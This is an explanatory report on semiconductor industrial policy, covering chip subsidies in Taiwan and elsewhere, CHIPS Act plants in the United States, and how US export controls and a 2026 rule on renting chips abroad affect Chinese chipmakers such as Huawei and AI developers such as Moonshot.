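TSMC owes its existence to a subsidy. Taiwan's government opened a pilot plant in the 1970s with technology from the American company RCA, trained engineers there, and passed their knowledge to private firms. It then provided $100 million to help TSMC build its first foundry in 1987. Goldberg and colleagues found no Taiwanese industrial policy for chips between 2010 and 2022, so Taiwan is the best example of a lead that continued after the government support that created it ended.

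Government money has been important almost everywhere. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that it was critical to the industry's growth, especially in its early years, and that most of it came as subsidies such as grants, tax breaks and cheap loans. Even the United States had government help in gaining its original lead. The armed forces bought 72 percent of the integrated circuits made in 1965 and required their contractors to share technology.

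Goldberg and colleagues identified 58 policies in 17 countries from 2010 to 2022, worth an average of $12.8 billion per country. That average excludes spending by Chinese provinces, which they estimated separately from press reports. With the provinces included, China spent far more in dollars than any other country, though South Korea spent more relative to the size of its economy. Goldberg and colleagues do not regard China as an outlier, given the size of its market.

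The Chinese figures are uncertain, and a national total can hide heavy support for a few companies. Bown and Wang cite an OECD finding that two Chinese chip companies, SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, received support worth more than 30 percent of their revenue over five years.

Money alone has not been enough to build a chip industry. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had done so without substantial foreign technology. Japan, Korea and Taiwan were American allies and could license it. Japan's trade ministry decided which firms could buy foreign licences, and in 40 percent of cases it forced changes to the terms in the Japanese buyer's favour. China used many of the same policies for decades but had more trouble finding willing partners. It also started late, and until the 2010s its home market was too small for it to demand technology in return for access.

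This pattern is persuasive but does not prove that foreign technology is necessary. Only a few countries have succeeded, and all of them had access to foreign technology. Nobody has yet seen what a rich and determined country would achieve without it, though China may become the first real test.

A subsidising country also has to consider who benefits from what its firms learn. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024) explains that the country keeps the learning that stays inside those firms but not the part that spills over to foreign producers.

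### American factories since the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building and equipping American chip plants, normally with no more than $3 billion per project, or about 15 percent of the cost of a $20 billion plant. In 2020 the American chip industry's trade association estimated that a plant cost 30 percent more to run in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and that foreign subsidies explained 40 to 70 percent of the gap. If so, matching those subsidies would still leave American plants 9 to 18 percent more expensive. The association was lobbying for subsidies, so its estimate may be high.

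TSMC's plant in Arizona is the most encouraging early result. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and planned to open it in 2024, then postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers. It began making 4-nanometre chips there in volume at the end of 2024, and said soon afterwards that yields were comparable with those in Taiwan. TSMC had already made such chips in Taiwan for about two years, so it understood the process well before moving it to Arizona. This shows that a firm can move its production knowledge abroad when it wants to, at least once the process is mature.

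TSMC probably had reasons besides the subsidy to invest in Arizona. The American government awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to invest there. TSMC raised the plan to $165 billion in March 2025, when the government was threatening tariffs on imported chips and American customers were ordering more AI processors.

Intel's results were less encouraging. The government awarded Intel nearly $7.9 billion, but in early 2025 the company postponed its first plant in Ohio until 2030 or later. That August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paid for mainly with grants it had already promised. Even with help paying for its plants, Intel still needed customers to fill them.

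None of these plants has run long enough to show whether the effects will last. The test will be whether TSMC and its customers keep choosing Arizona for new processes after the grants are spent.

### China's accelerators since 2022

Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips before the United States tightened export controls, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). A lead that large should give way only to a large shock, such as these controls. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the United States restricted exports of the most advanced chips in October 2022, and a year later stopped Nvidia from selling versions that fell just below the limits.

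By the first half of 2026, Nvidia had about a third of Chinese accelerator shipments and Huawei had over a quarter. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that in October Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, but he gave no sales figures. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of that market.

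A change in American policy showed how much of this shift buyers had chosen. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. The conditions included a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States and a cap on volume at half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By the end of May, the American government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to HeadTopics.

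Few H200s reached mainland China. The Chinese government restricted imports to help domestic chipmakers, and by August it had let ByteDance and Tencent bring in about 10,000 each (Goel, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). In November about 600,000 were still in Hong Kong.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, it had stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

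Chinese AI companies evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips. Goel reports that they increasingly use Chinese chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training. Huawei's market share therefore depends heavily on both governments' restrictions. If both governments lifted them now, Nvidia would probably recover much of its training business.

That may change as Chinese software improves. ServerNews reports that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, believes software was the main obstacle for its accelerators, but that this has changed in the past 18 months as leading laboratories have come to depend less on CUDA. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but the AI developer DeepSeek has also released tools that make Huawei's chips easier for others to use.

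### What Chinese factories lack

Huawei cannot make enough accelerators even for China. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent because of component shortages, while DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre. HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei supplies only 3 percent of the world's AI chips, compared with nearly two thirds for Nvidia.

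Chinese chipmakers are limited partly by lithography. They cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older deep ultraviolet ones and print the finest layers in several passes. If each pass left 99 percent of chips undamaged, printing ten layers in one pass each would give a yield of 90 percent. With four passes per layer, the yield would be 67 percent, and each working chip would cost 35 percent more, before counting the extra machine time.

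Huawei hopes to get around this with a method it calls LogicFolding. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, the company aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It also connects more chips to make up for each one being weaker. That can work, but it uses more wafers, memory and electricity for the same amount of computing.

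High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling it to China, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume. CXMT has reportedly begun a trial run of one version. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but does not reveal who makes it. CXMT's success with ordinary DRAM shows that a Chinese chipmaker can do well with older lithography machines when its customers do not need the most advanced product, but training accelerators are a much harder market for it to supply.

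### How export controls both help and hurt Chinese chipmakers

Export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, much like the one Japan's memory firms had. The extra orders help them fill plants and gain experience. But the same controls cut them off from foreign equipment, engineers and customers that could have helped them learn faster.

To compare these effects, suppose the world buys 100 units of advanced chips a year. With open trade, Chinese chipmakers make 5 and learn something from the other 95. Under controls, they make 25 for customers who can no longer import, but learn nothing from abroad. The table shows the experience they gain from one year's production, for different values of how much they learn from a foreign unit relative to one of their own.

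| Learning from a foreign unit | Experience with open trade | Experience under controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (Goldberg and colleagues, foundries) | 18 | 25 |
| 0.21 (break-even) | 25 | 25 |
| 0.32 (Irwin and Klenow, memory) | 35 | 25 |

The controls speed up Chinese learning under the foundry estimate but slow it under the memory estimate. The volumes are invented, and some foreign knowledge would still get through, making the controls less effective. But the calculation also leaves out equipment. Practice improves yields on machines a factory already has, but it cannot replace a machine the factory can't buy. Controls on equipment therefore do more lasting harm to Chinese chipmakers than controls on chips, which also protect them from competition with Nvidia.

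*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) describes a disagreement among American policymakers. One side wants to sell China good chips so that it has less reason to learn to make them, while the other wants to deny China computing power now. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese government kept most H200s out even when the United States allowed their sale. American sales cannot reduce China's incentive to build its own chip industry if the Chinese government has already decided to protect that industry.

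Japan's protected memory makers soon became exporters, but Huawei has no plan to export accelerators on a large scale because it cannot make enough to meet demand at home. More orders do not quickly increase its production.

### The new limits on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also used Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers. These rentals gave Chinese developers computing power without creating orders for Chinese chipmakers.

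Under a new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip shipments.

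The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), while frontier developers train on tens of thousands.

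Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several linked sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the bureau will decide each case separately, so the rule may not be a complete ban.

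The Chinese developer Moonshot is especially exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains its models on and prefers overseas suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall, and Moonshot's next flagship model might not appear until mid-2027.

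Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Those using a mixture may suffer less. Delays also have more than one cause. Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

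Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too. The company also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. If it switches, its engineers will have to rewrite and tune its training software for those chips. That software would still work if the United States later withdrew the rule, so Nvidia would have to win back a customer that no longer depended on it.
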